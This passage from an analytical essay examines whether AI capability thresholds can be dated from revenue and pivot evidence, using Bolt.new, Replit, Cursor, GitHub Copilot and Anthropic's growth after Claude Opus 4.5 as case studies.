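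Looking for jumps in growth can fail to reveal thresholds that come in quick succession. Suppose models cross a new threshold every six months, each crossing opens a market three times as large as the one before, and each market fills up along the curve in the table, reaching 33% after six months and 86% after twelve. When the newest market is six months old and will eventually be worth $90 million a year, it brings in $30 million, the one before it $26 million and all the older ones $15 million, for a total of $71 million. The total roughly triples every six months, to $212 million and then $636 million.

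Each market grows more slowly as it fills, but total revenue keeps tripling every six months. Monthly growth stays between 17% and 24% and is highest just after each crossing, but ordinary noise in revenue could easily hide a variation of that size. An analyst who looked for a jump would find none, even though models had crossed a threshold every six months.

The end of the series would be easier to see. If no new threshold followed the $90 million market, revenue would grow by 72% instead of 200% over the next six months, from $71 million to $122 million.

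Smooth growth doesn't prove there were many thresholds, however, since existing customers may be buying more. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow the standard S-curve once the measure includes how intensively people use them, as revenue does. A programmer who moves from a $20 plan to a $200 one adds as much revenue as nine new subscribers at $20. Separating new markets from heavier use requires figures for each product, and ideally for each group of customers who started in the same month.

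## Products shelved and revived after a new model

An adoption curve can look the same whether customers were waiting for a better model or had not yet heard of the product. Some companies tried to build a product on one model, gave up, and tried again on a newer one. They already had the idea, so ignorance can't explain their delay. If the same people build the same product twice and change only the model, the model is the likely reason the second attempt worked, though in practice other things always change too.

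### How StackBlitz came to launch Bolt.new

StackBlitz spent seven years on WebContainers, software that runs a complete programming environment inside a browser tab, so users don't have to install anything. Developers liked it, but few would pay for it. *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months* (Poyar) puts the company's annualized revenue before Bolt.new at $0.7 million. According to *Why Bolt.new Won and Most DevTools AI Pivots Failed* (Melnikova, 2025), the board told chief executive Eric Simons in December 2023 that he had until the end of 2024 to show real progress or close the company.

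Early in 2024, StackBlitz built a prototype that turned a written request into an application. Simons described what went wrong in Latent Space's interview *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, six weeks after the product launched. The leading models of the time, which he didn't name, could not write code accurately and quickly enough unless the team added a lot of software to look up relevant material for them, which caused other problems. StackBlitz shelved the idea. After it got early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw the code the model wrote, it decided it could build the product.

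Poyar dates the change of course to July 1 and the launch, a single post on Twitter, to October 3. Bolt.new added $60,000 of annualized revenue on its first day and $80,000 on its second, according to Segal's report for Contrary Research. The first day's figure corresponds to about 550 subscribers at the launch price of $9 a month.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step | Time since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release |
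|---|---|---|---|
| Team builds and shelves the prototype | January or February 2024 | | 4 to 5 months before |
| Team sees Claude 3.5 Sonnet | May or June 2024 | 3 to 5 months | up to 7 weeks before |
| Company changes course | July 1, 2024 | up to 2 months | 11 days |
| Bolt.new launches | October 3, 2024 | 94 days | 105 days |
| Revenue reaches $4 million a year | about October 31, 2024 | 4 weeks | 133 days |
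| Revenue reaches $20 million a year | late November 2024 | 4 weeks | 161 days |
| Revenue reaches $40 million a year | February or March 2025 | about 3 months | about 8 months |

The accounts disagree on several of these dates. Evil Martians' *bolt.new from StackBlitz* dates the team's discovery of the model to May or June, while Poyar and Segal both say June. Simons said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Software Supernova* that reaching $20 million took eight weeks, but Poyar says three months. Simons's statements at the time favour the shorter figure. In the sixth week he told Latent Space that Bolt.new had recently been adding about half a million dollars of annualized revenue a day, up from about $100,000 a day three weeks earlier. At that rate, the total would have reached $20 million nine or ten weeks after launch, and growth was still speeding up. Segal dates the $40 million to March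 2025, while Sacra's *Bolt.new at $40M ARR* estimates February.

Building the product took up most of the lag. StackBlitz needed only days or weeks to see what the model could do, then 94 days to build, and customers responded almost immediately. Outsiders had to wait a little longer because they depended on what the company chose to announce. Simons was publicizing the $4 million figure on November 12, 145 days after the model's release.

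### What changed between the two attempts

The founders, the idea and WebContainers were the same in both attempts, but the team knew more when it returned to the prototype in July than it had in February. Dominic Elm, a founding engineer with a background in machine learning, had been leading its work on AI over the previous year.

They also designed a new interface. StackBlitz's existing product was a code editor for developers, and Simons said that its whole flow no longer made sense once a model could write the code. Bolt.new opened with an empty text box instead. This interface probably needed a better model to work at all, so it probably doesn't explain the success by itself. Hiding the code from people who can't read it makes each failure worse, because they can't repair it themselves. In the decision rule, this raises L and therefore the success rate that the model has to reach.

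The board's deadline is a harder difference to account for. StackBlitz had to try something in 2024, and it might have revived the prototype that summer even if the new model had been only slightly better. Simons does not seem to have expected much. He told Latent Space that a couple of hundred thousand dollars of annualized revenue after the first month would have amazed the company, and that it had expected more business from licensing WebContainers to other firms. The deadline can explain why the team tried again in July, but not why the generated code now worked or why strangers paid for it.

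Claude 3.5 Sonnet also cost a fifth as much as Claude 3 Opus, and Bolt.new used many tokens because it sent the model as much of the user's project as it could. Segal calculated that the tokens in Bolt.new's later $20 plan would cost $22.50 to $45 at Anthropic's published prices for batch processing. At Claude 3 Opus's prices, five times higher, they would have cost $112 to $225. Even if Claude 3 Opus had been able to do the work, StackBlitz could hardly have sold the plan for $20 a month. Simons said the company had taken almost no margin so far, so some customers may have gained from the product only because StackBlitz sold it nearly at cost. The complaint about the earlier models was that their code was bad and slow, which points to a capability threshold, but the low price probably also affected how many people bought the product.

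### The model or the runtime

Simons has credited different things on different occasions. Evil Martians quote him calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period". In *Software Supernova*, recorded a few months later, he described WebContainers as the company's "crown jewel" and the key to Bolt.new's unusual growth. He told Latent Space that the "big explosive reason" was probably that nobody else had been trying to run programming environments in a browser tab. Setting up such an environment is hardest for people who can't code, and they turned out to be the largest group of customers.

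These statements conflict less than they seem to, because Simons was explaining both why the product became possible in 2024 and why StackBlitz did better than its rivals. WebContainers already existed when the prototype failed in February, so the runtime can't explain why the product later became possible. Melnikova said "Everybody has access to Anthropic," so the model can't explain StackBlitz's advantage over its rivals.

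The new model and StackBlitz's own work may still both have been necessary. Simons estimated that the model made the product about ten times as capable, and that the company's work on prompts and agents multiplied that by another three or four. If a product had to become 20 times as capable before anyone would pay for it, the model alone would fall short, and so would StackBlitz's work on a much weaker model, but together they would reach 30 or 40. The runtime contributed to StackBlitz's share because it could detect errors at every level, from the build process to the finished page, and Bolt.new gave users a button that sent those errors back to the model for another try. A company with weaker tools would have needed a better model, and would have dated the threshold later.

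### Replit Agent and Lovable

Two rivals help show how much Bolt.new's success depended on its runtime. Replit, which had run an online programming platform since 2016, launched an app builder called Replit Agent in September 2024. The Agent ran each user's project on a rented cloud computer instead of in the browser. Lovable reached $40 million in annualized revenue about as fast as Bolt.new did, and Segal dates this to April 2025. In Asplund's *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, Simons said that WebContainers saved Bolt.new the cloud costs that other app builders had to pay. If they paid those costs and still grew, running in the browser helped Bolt.new's profits but was not necessary for selling an app builder.

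The three products shared a model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called it "a huge unlock for the entire industry" in Albergotti's transcript of a January 2025 interview. Lee (2025), a journalist with no evident stake in these companies, counts Lovable and Bolt.new among the tools that the model made possible. All three products reached the market between September and November 2024, within about five months of the model's release. They are not three independent tests, because AI coding was getting a lot of attention at the time and the makers of the later products could see that the earlier ones were selling.

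Replit is a weaker before-and-after comparison than StackBlitz because Masad seems to have changed course before Claude 3.5 Sonnet arrived. He set up an "Agent Task Force" when, in his words, "it wasn't clear that it was possible", and laid off staff in May 2024, a month before the model came out. Dating the threshold to Replit's change of strategy would probably put it too early. The useful date is when the product began to work, which the interview doesn't give exactly.

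Model release dates are easy to confuse. Albergotti (2025), in *Replit CEO on AI breakthroughs*, attributes Replit Agent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and adds that this model set a coding record in October. But the October update to the model set that record, after Replit had launched Agent in September. A reader who missed this mistake would conclude that Agent needed the update.

Replit's revenue is also harder to establish than Bolt.new's. Masad said it had grown fivefold in five or six months. Sacra's *Metered Agent Pricing Drives Replit Revenue* estimates annualized revenue at $2.7 million in April 2024, $16 million at the end of that year and $70 million in April 2025, which roughly fits Masad's claim. Platformer reported in 2026 that Replit expected to reach $1 billion by the end of the year, up from total revenue of $2.8 million in 2024. The $2.8 million is hard to reconcile with Sacra's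 estimates. At Sacra's estimated rates, Replit would have made $3.8 million in 2024 even if its revenue had stayed at $225,000 a month from January to November and only risen to $1.33 million in December.

Sacra attributes much of the jump in Replit's revenue to a new pricing scheme. Replit used to charge a flat monthly fee priced for hobbyists, but from late 2024 it charged more for heavier use. StackBlitz also changed its pricing in Bolt.new's first weeks, after subscribers used up their $9 allowance within a day and asked to buy more. It doubled the lowest price and added plans at $50, $100 and $200. Customers would not have wanted to buy more if the model didn't work, but the revenue figures are as large as they are in large part because companies found a way to charge for heavy use.

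Earlier models could already build part of an application. In October 2023, eight months before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the web-hosting company Vercel announced v0, a tool that generates user interfaces from a written description. The tool built only the interface, not the database and logins behind it. The threshold that models crossed in 2024 was therefore building whole applications.

### Founders' accounts and the missing failures

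Almost everything known about the February prototype comes from Simons, who told the story after it had ended well. Such stories tend to get tidier. In *Software Supernova*, Simons recalled thinking that StackBlitz might have to start working out how to wind down. In Poyar's later version, the company was "weeks away from shutting down", although the deadline Melnikova describes was still almost three months off when Bolt.new launched. Simons could likewise remember the prototype's failure as clearer than it was. A dated recording of the prototype failing on a few requests would be much better evidence than the recollection.

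In a TED talk in October 2023, Masad described software that builds applications on request and said he didn't know whether it would arrive that decade. Albergotti also remembered him saying in an earlier interview that it would not happen for the foreseeable future. Masad gave the talk eleven months before Replit began selling such a product, so he did not invent his doubts afterwards to fit the outcome. Replit's comparison between old and new models is looser than StackBlitz's, but its evidence of earlier doubt is better.

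Most people who tell the Bolt.new story have a stake in it. Evil Martians have worked for StackBlitz since 2021, and Melnikova is their head of new business. One of Latent Space's hosts invested in StackBlitz and advised on the launch. The venture capital firm Madrona also invested, and its *Investing in StackBlitz* credits both the years of work on WebContainers and the new AI agent. StackBlitz depended on Anthropic for early access and as its main supplier, and Anthropic's *Hear from our customers* advertises Bolt.new's first $4 million as a success for Claude.

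Simons had a reason to flatter his supplier, but a stronger reason to praise his own technology to investors, since a company whose success comes from a model anyone can rent is easy to copy. He still estimated, in front of one of his investors, that the model mattered more than his team's work on top of it. That estimate deserves more weight than the line about enabling technology, which Evil Martians published soon after Anthropic's own case study.

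Failures are harder to find. Melnikova says that most such pivots fail, and lists typical mistakes, such as adding a chatbot to an existing product or building elaborate interfaces without talking to users, but she doesn't name any of the companies. Simons said in early 2025 that only Cursor and Bolt.new had pulled ahead of the other startups selling AI coding tools, several of which were making between $5 million and $15 million a year. At that revenue, they count as modest successes rather than failures. The closest to a documented disappointment with the same model is StackBlitz's plan to license WebContainers to other makers of AI products. Simons had expected licensing to be the larger business, but six weeks after the launch, Bolt.new was bringing in nearly all the new revenue.

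Suppose forty teams rebuilt their products around Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the summer of 2024 and three did well. Interviewers would speak to those three, who would all credit the model, although the other 37 had used it too. Anyone who concluded that a startup only needed the new model would be badly wrong. This bias affects the estimated date of the threshold much less, because one success is enough to show that the model could support a product. Disproving that date would require finding a team that had already sold a similar product on an older model.

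Survivorship does distort the date in another way. The leading developers release major models every few months, so almost any successful launch comes soon after a release, and a founder can sincerely credit the latest model even if it made no difference. StackBlitz is different because its earlier attempt, in February, failed. Lovable also launched within months of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there is no record of an earlier attempt, so the timing could be a coincidence.

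### Dating the threshold from a pivot

An analyst looking only at Bolt.new's revenue growth would date the capability threshold to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October, which is later than the product's history suggests. Anthropic released the update 19 days after Bolt.new launched, and over the following weeks the revenue that Bolt.new added per day rose about fivefold. Simons told Latent Space that the update, together with a new version of Bolt.new's own agent, had produced "a huge bump in conversion", meaning that more visitors became paying customers. But StackBlitz also introduced its higher prices and fixed many bugs that autumn, and a popular tutorial video appeared in November.

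StackBlitz committed to the pivot in July, and customers paid from the product's first day, when only the June version of the model existed. The product therefore didn't need the October update, and the first model that could support this kind of app builder was the one that scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, not 49%. The update may still have made the product good enough for other users. Simons mentioned one who couldn't get an application to work in the first week but came back six weeks later and was delighted with the product.

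Simons's view that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the turning point is plausible, but the two attempts alone can't confirm it. The failure in February and success by June show only that some model crossed the threshold in between. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May. Unless the team retried its prototype on both, either could have been good enough first.

Even so, the pivot dates the crossing more precisely than revenue does. If revenue took off at the launch on October 3 and lagged the crossing by two to eight months, the crossing happened between early February and early August. The pivot narrows this to between February and June, without any assumption about how quickly customers adopt. However, it is very weak evidence of the size of the market. The people who knew the product best would have been amazed by a few hundred thousand dollars in the first month,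 and they got $4 million. The pivot also doesn't show whether customers will stay, and many of the consumers who rushed to Bolt.new later left.

A pivot also gives outsiders no earlier warning than revenue does if they hear about it only after the revenue appears. Bolt.new was already making millions when Simons told Latent Space about the shelved prototype, which he said the company had hardly discussed in public. A forecaster who wanted to know sooner would have to ask companies what they had shelved and why, and again after each new model. Each shelved prototype would then serve as a small private benchmark, which a model passes when the company decides to spend the next three months building the product.

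## Revenue of coding tools and the labs that supply them

The code editor Cursor was already on sale when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, so we can compare its growth before and after the release, which is impossible for Bolt.new. GitHub Copilot is a useful comparison because it ran only on OpenAI's models until November 2024. The table lists the annualized revenue of Cursor, Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code alongside the main releases. For Copilot, it gives the number of paying subscribers where Microsoft has published that instead of revenue.

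| Date | Release or event | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | | $1 million | about $105 million | |
| April 2024 | | $4 million | | |
| June or August 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 20) | about $19 million | | |
| October 2024 | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 22) | $48 million | | |
| November 2024 | Copilot offers Claude (November 1) | $65 million | about $400 million | |
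| January 2025 | | $100 million | about 2.7 million subscribers | |
| March 2025 | Claude Code preview (February 24) | $200 million | | |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 and general release of Claude Code (May 22) | | | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24) | over $1 billion | | |
| January 2026 | | | 4.7 million subscribers | |
| February 2026 | | $2 billion | | over $2.5 billion |
| May or June 2026 | | $2.7 billion or $4 billion | | |

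Few of these figures come from the companies. Asplund's *Cursor at $65M ARR* estimates Cursor's revenue for 2023 and November 2024. It also estimates that Copilot's revenue grew 281% in a year to $400 million, which implies the $105 million. TechCrunch got the April and October figures from anonymous sources, according to Best of AI's summary of its report, *In just 4 months AI coding assistant Cursor raised another $100M* (2024). Cursor announced the $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, Google back $2.3B round for AI code editor startup Cursor* (2025), but the $2 billion comes from an unnamed source cited by Bloomberg, according to Çelebi's *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (2026). For mid-2026, Sacra's *Cursor* estimates $4 billion, while 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company on a Chinese financial news site, gives $2.7 billion.

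Sacra's *Cursor at $200M ARR* reports that the sales and marketing team at Windsurf, the other large AI code editor of the period, grew from 3 people in February 2024 to 75 in April 2025. Any growth in Windsurf's revenue during those months would be poor evidence about models, since the larger team could account for it. Cursor's revenue is better evidence because the company hired its first salesperson only in late 2024. *This AI Startup Spent $0 on Marketing* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Cursor reached $100 million in revenue without spending anything on marketing.

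### Cursor before and after Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Cursor's revenue rose twelvefold between April and October 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released midway through that period. If each user paid $20 a month, the number of paying users rose from about 17,000 to 200,000. Revenue grew by 51% a month over this period, but it had already been growing by about 41% a month since the end of 2023, so much of the rise could be a continuation of earlier growth rather than the effect of a newly crossed threshold.

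A product that started from $1 million at the end of 2023 and grew by a steady 42% a month would reach $4.1 million in April, $34 million in October, $99 million in January and $200 million in March. Cursor's actual October figure was 40% higher, which is about one month ahead of that growth path. Even if Claude 3.5 Sonnet caused the whole difference, its visible effect by October was about a month's growth. This comparison depends heavily on the starting figure, though. If Cursor's revenue at the end of 2023 was $2 million instead of $1 million, it grew by only 19% a month until April and sped up greatly afterwards.

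One more revenue figure falls inside the critical period, but its date is uncertain. Sacra's *Cursor at $100M ARR* puts revenue at about $19 million when investors valued the company at $400 million. It dates this funding round to June. SiliconANGLE's *Anysphere reportedly raises $100M for its AI-driven Cursor code editor* (2024), published in December, places the same valuation four months earlier, in August. Perhaps Cursor agreed to the deal in June and announced it in August.

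| Date of the $19 million figure | Monthly growth from April to that date | Monthly growth from that date to October |
|---|---|---|
| June | 118% | 26% |
| August | 48% | 59% |

With the June date, Cursor grew fastest before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released, or at the latest during the model's first ten days on sale, and then slowed sharply. If we use the August date, growth sped up a little over the summer instead, so a two-month error in one estimate is enough to reverse the conclusion.

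Cursor could also improve without a new model from Anthropic. According to Asplund, it uses models from both Anthropic and OpenAI to write code, and its own smaller models to predict the programmer's next edit. A rise in the spring of 2024 could have come from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, better edit prediction or the ordinary growth of a young product.

### Copilot as a comparison

GitHub's *Bringing developer choice to Copilot* announced that Copilot, which had until then used a series of OpenAI models from Codex to GPT-4o, would add Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model became available to all customers on November 1, 2024, according to GitHub's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now available to all Copilot users* (2024). If access to Claude made coding tools grow rapidly, Copilot should have grown faster after that date.

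Growth seems to have slowed instead. Before Claude arrived, the number of organizations using Copilot rose by 180% in a year to more than 77,000, as Microsoft (2024) told investors in July, and Asplund estimates that revenue grew by 281% in the year to November. Afterwards, the number of paying subscribers rose by 75% in the year to January 2026, when Microsoft (2026) reported 4.7 million. These growth rates measure different things, but the drop is so large that the change of unit probably doesn't explain all of it.

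Claude may still have helped Copilot's users. At first they could choose it only in the chat window, and in companies an administrator had to switch it on. Copilot also charged a flat subscription, so its revenue wouldn't reflect any benefit to existing customers. And a product with millions of subscribers can hardly keep tripling. But the comparison does show that adding a better model doesn't make every coding product surge. Cursor's lead must have come from the way it used the model, or from things unrelated to the model.

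Copilot also grew substantially without Claude. By Asplund's figures, it added about $295 million of annualized revenue in the year to November 2024, while Cursor added $64 million. Much of that year's growth in spending on AI coding tools therefore went to a product built on OpenAI's models, which is a reason not to attribute all of it to Anthropic's June release.

### Matches by chance

A surge in revenue can follow a model release by coincidence, as Lovable's launch may have done. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released four major models between late April and late October 2024, or one every six and a half weeks. If releases came exactly every six weeks, every date would fall within three weeks of one. An analyst who accepted a gap of up to three weeks in either direction would then find a release to match any surge, including one caused by an advertising campaign.

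A stricter rule makes a match stronger evidence. Suppose releases come every g weeks and the analyst counts a surge as a match only if it starts within d weeks after a release. The probability that an unrelated surge matches by chance is d/g, and the probability that k unrelated surges all do is (d/g)^k. With a release every six weeks and a one-week limit, one unrelated surge has a 1 in 6 chance of matching, and three have a 1 in 216 chance of all matching.

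Cursor's figures for 2024 can't pass a test like this because they are mostly one to four months apart, too far apart to show in which week its growth changed. The lag between a release and its adoption is also uncertain, so several releases could explain each surge.

A forecaster could avoid the problem by naming the release, the lag and the products before the revenue is known. In June 2024, for example, a forecaster could have written that revenue growth would speed up within two months for products running on Claude but not for Copilot. Someone working with old data can partly avoid the problem by looking at what followed every major release, including the disappointing ones. Cursor's growth averaged 41% a month between January and March 2025 but 22% a month between March and November, although Claude 4 came out in May. Anyone who counts the summer of 2024 as evidence that releases drive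 revenue has to count this period as evidence against it. Another check is to shift all the release dates forward or back by the same random number of weeks, repeat this many times, and see how often the shifted dates fit the revenue as well as the real ones do.

A large surge can also be useful evidence even when its date is imprecise. If growth doubles or triples after one release and hardly changes after ten others, the frequency of releases no longer explains the match, though another event in the same months still might. Evidence other than revenue also helps, such as the prototype that StackBlitz had shelved before Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released.

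### What goes into a revenue figure

Most of Cursor's early customers could leave at the end of any month, although the word "recurring" in ARR suggests a contract. Sacra attributes the $100 million to about 360,000 customers, mostly individual developers, paying an average of $276 a year. Wiz, a security company, took longer to reach the same revenue, with about 260 corporate customers paying $384,000 each. Cursor's later figures may not be ARR. Silicon Canals points out that the $2 billion was a run-rate estimate attributed to a person familiar with the business. By then, companies brought in about 60% of Cursor's revenue. Because companies buy more slowly than individuals, the lag in Cursor's revenue probably grew over the two years the table covers.

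Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's reported run rates are not badly inflated. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, equal to $67 billion a year. Press reports had put the run rate at $65 billion at the end of July.

Revenue can also grow because a company sells something for less than it costs. 鲍 reports that Cursor's gross margin stayed negative, which means that serving its customers cost more than they paid. Walker (2025) explains in *Cursor Went From 1M to 1B Revenue in Two Years* that investors accept this because such fast growth "completely overwhelms" concerns about margin and profit. Customers may benefit from the subsidy, which works like a price cut, but their payments don't prove that the model was worth what it cost to run.

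The labs also gave large discounts. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, calculated that the tokens used in 30 days on two $100 subscriptions would have cost $2,180 at list prices. List prices include the labs' profit, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have lost much less than $1,980 on this customer, or nothing. The discount matters mainly because companies can end it. If this customer moved from the flat fee to list prices and kept the same usage, they would pay about eleven times as much, and revenue would surge without any new use.

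A shortage of computing capacity has the opposite effect. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that demand exceeded supply and that it had to divide its new capacity among outside customers, research, and its own products, including GitHub Copilot. When customers are waiting for capacity, revenue rises when new servers start running, regardless of when the model became good enough. Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX, which owns large AI data centres, $1.25 billion a month for capacity, and said this would let it raise usage limits. Some of its growth that summer may therefore have come from demand that already existed in the spring.

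### Counting the same dollar twice

When a programmer pays Cursor $100 and Cursor passes $80 of it to Anthropic, the two companies report $180 of revenue between them, though the programmer spent only $100. Adding up the revenue of all AI companies therefore overstates the market. If revenue at both Cursor and Anthropic surges in the same quarter, an analyst may also count two independent confirmations of a capability threshold, even though the same customers' spending produced both increases.

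The revenue of coding tools overlapped heavily with that of the labs supplying them in 2025. The Information wrote that summer that Cursor's growth was directly contributing to Anthropic's, and Willison cites a VentureBeat report that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together supplied $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue. If Cursor's revenue grew evenly between March and November, it was taking in roughly $500 million a year by the summer, and Copilot perhaps slightly more. The two products would then have been paying Anthropic more than they collected from all their customers. These figures are too rough to prove that, but it fits the reports of negative margins.

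A current or former Cursor employee quoted by 鲍 says that Cursor once supplied 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. This can't be right for the beginning of 2025, when Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion and Cursor's was about $100 million. Cursor would have had to spend four or five times its revenue on Claude. The claim might be true of an earlier period, when Anthropic's revenue was smaller.

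Since then the two series have diverged. Claude Code competes with Cursor, and 鲍 describes developers announcing on social media that they had cancelled one for the other. When a customer switches from Cursor to Claude Code, Anthropic receives the full subscription instead of Cursor's wholesale payment, so its revenue can rise without any new adoption. In January 2026 Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, told staff that the company had to build its own models, and it later developed its Composer models from an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's revenue in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence about Claude than its revenue in 2024 was.

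OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for what they sell through cloud providers such as Microsoft. If a customer pays a provider $100 for Claude, Anthropic records $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. For certain such sales, OpenAI records only the share it keeps. An accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) says the choice depends on who controls the relationship with the customer, and that companies with the same business can reasonably reach different answers. A source told Axios that OpenAI's method would reduce Anthropic's figure by about 6% to 10%, from $65 billion to between $58.5 billion and $61 billion. This matters for comparing the two companies but hardly affects the dating of a threshold, because a method that adds the same percentage every month leaves the growth rate unchanged. Only a shift of sales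 towards or away from the cloud providers would distort the growth rate.

### The surge after Opus 4.5

Anthropic's revenue growth changed much more clearly than Cursor's. The figures for 2025 come from The Information, and those from December 2025 onwards come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI.

| Period | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Average growth per month |
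|---|---|---|
| January to mid-2025 | $1 billion to $4 billion | 26% |
| Mid-2025 to December 2025 | $4 billion to $9 billion | 14% |
| January to March 2026 | $9 billion to over $27 billion | over 44% |
| April to July 2026 | over $27 billion to $65 billion | under 25% |

Growth roughly halved in the second half of 2025, then at least tripled in the quarter after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, then fell back. An earlier Epoch AI analysis compared a single exponential fit to Anthropic's revenue with two curves joined at a break. It found moderate evidence that growth slowed in July 2025, from tenfold to sevenfold a year. If Anthropic had continued to grow sevenfold a year from $9 billion, its revenue would have reached $28 billion by the end of July 2026, or about $34 billion at tenfold. The actual figure was about twice as high. Epoch AI published its fit before most of this growth happened,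 so it did not choose the trend to make the surge look big.

Users noticed a change in coding tools before it appeared in revenue. Willison holds that the models of November 2025, Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, together with the coding agents built around them, were the first to get useful work done reliably. Claude Code passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue in early February, nine months after its general release. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, took this as a sign that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity", and the group moved its predicted dates for automated programming earlier partly for that reason. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst also names Claude Code as the biggest cause of Anthropic's growth. But with only the launch date and the $2.5 billion figure, we can't tell whether Claude Code's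 growth sped up after Opus 4.5 or had been just as fast all autumn.

Customers switching between coding tools can't explain the surge. Cursor would have been the most likely to lose customers, but its revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between November and February. Its monthly growth rate rose from 22% to 26%, at a size where most companies' growth slows.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to explain with a capability threshold. Subtracting Anthropic's revenue from You and Bye's totals for the two companies leaves OpenAI with about $5.5 billion at the start of 2025, $21 billion a year later and $40 billion in August 2026. Its revenue grew 3.8-fold in 2025 and about threefold a year in 2026, so its growth slowed a little while Anthropic's accelerated. General excitement about AI would presumably have lifted both companies, so it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's surge. But if GPT-5.1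 crossed the same threshold in the same month, OpenAI's growth should have sped up too. Its coding revenue may have done so without visibly affecting the total, because virtually all of OpenAI's revenue in mid-2025 still came from ChatGPT subscriptions.

The best rival explanation is a change in prices. Anthropic moved its enterprise plan from seats with included usage to $20 a seat plus list prices for every token. The company told The Information that it made the change in November 2025, the month of Opus 4.5, and existing customers moved to the new terms when they renewed. If half of Anthropic's revenue came from such contracts, a quarter of them came up for renewal between January and March, and renewal multiplied the bill by five, total revenue would rise by 50%. It rose by more than 200%. For repricing alone to explain that increase, renewal would have had to multiply bills by more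 than 17.

These shares are invented, but they suggest that repricing contributed but was not the main cause. Customers also had to accept the new bills. Willison mentions that the ride-hailing company Uber used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. He observes that when Uber set the budget in 2025, it could not have foreseen demand for a tool that only became really good in November.

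The price cut that came with Opus 4.5 probably contributed too. The older Opus models cost three times as much per token, so customers who switched from them and tripled their spending were using about nine times as many tokens. How much of that increase came from the lower price can't be determined from revenue.

Revenue dates the crossing to within a few months at best. The jump came in the first quarter of 2026, and Willison thinks the effect on large companies' budgets arrived only in April, so the lag ran from about one month to five. Counting back up to five months from January puts the crossing between August and January, when the leading developers released several models. The case for Opus 4.5 in particular rests on what users reported in November, though the revenue shows that a great many people agreed with them.

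### One jump or a series of jumps

You and Bye look at OpenAI and Anthropic together so customers moving between them don't affect the result. Their combined annualized revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled from $6.5 billion to $30 billion in 2025, and then grew at a rate of 7.5-fold a year to reach $105 billion by August 2026. Growth normally slows as companies of this size get larger.

The first interpretation is that coding agents passed a critical threshold around the time of Opus 4.5, which temporarily accelerated revenue growth. OpenAI's revenue followed a similar pattern earlier. It rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and then growth slowed to threefold in 2024. Growth in spending on coding agents could slow in the same way once most programmers who can benefit from them have them.

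On the second reading, each new level of capability starts its own adoption curve. Coding agents would then be one of several such curves, and growth would continue as long as models kept crossing thresholds that open large new markets. You and Bye suggest that carrying out large projects and automating office work outside programming may be two future thresholds.

Both readings assume that a threshold caused the surge, so neither adds evidence that it did. They differ about the future, but a slowdown alone wouldn't show which is right. The two companies nearly doubled their combined revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and took about four months to double it again, but the second reading also predicts slower growth between thresholds. Growth has to slow eventually under either reading. You and Bye calculate, very naively by their own account, that AI revenue would be as large as today's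 world economy in about six years if it tripled every year.

Another surge, in a different kind of work, would be much better evidence for a series of thresholds. It would have to begin soon after models became able to do that work, with prices and usage limits roughly unchanged, and it would be stronger evidence if someone had predicted which kind of work it would be. Continued growth in coding alone would fit a single threshold with a long adoption curve. There have been two surges so far, one after ChatGPT and one about three years later, after Opus 4.5. This counts slightly against the view that the latest surge is the last, but two are too few to establish a pattern.

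A long gap between better models would also help distinguish the readings. If a single wave of adoption is driving the growth, revenue should keep rising along its curve even without a new model. If each step in capability matters, growth should slow during the gap and recover after the next good release. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz attributes this to a period of relatively weak models, though others attribute it to seasonal effects.

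The companies already have more direct evidence. Morningstar's analyst wanted to know from Anthropic's accounts how many customers pay and whether they keep increasing their spending. If customers who joined before November 2025 spent a steady amount until Opus 4.5 and then tripled their spending within weeks, on the same price plan, the slow spread of news could not explain the increase, because they already had the product. If most of the new revenue came instead from first-time customers who used the agents for the same work as earlier customers, the growth would look like diffusion, and the surge would be better evidence of how fast programmers heard of Claude Code than of how many thresholds remain.

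## Usage and user retention after model releases

A surge in revenue includes payments from people who signed up out of curiosity, most of whom will leave within a few months if the product doesn't help them. Cohort retention filters them out by measuring what share of the users who started in a given month are still active some months later. Over 20 tasks, the programmer in the earlier bug-fix example would lose about $126 with the 33% model and gain about $162 with the 49% one. Sign-up figures would be the same in both cases, but the programmer using the weaker model would probably have left by the fifth month. The drawback is that five-month retention takes five months to observe.

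### Launch cohorts on OpenRouter

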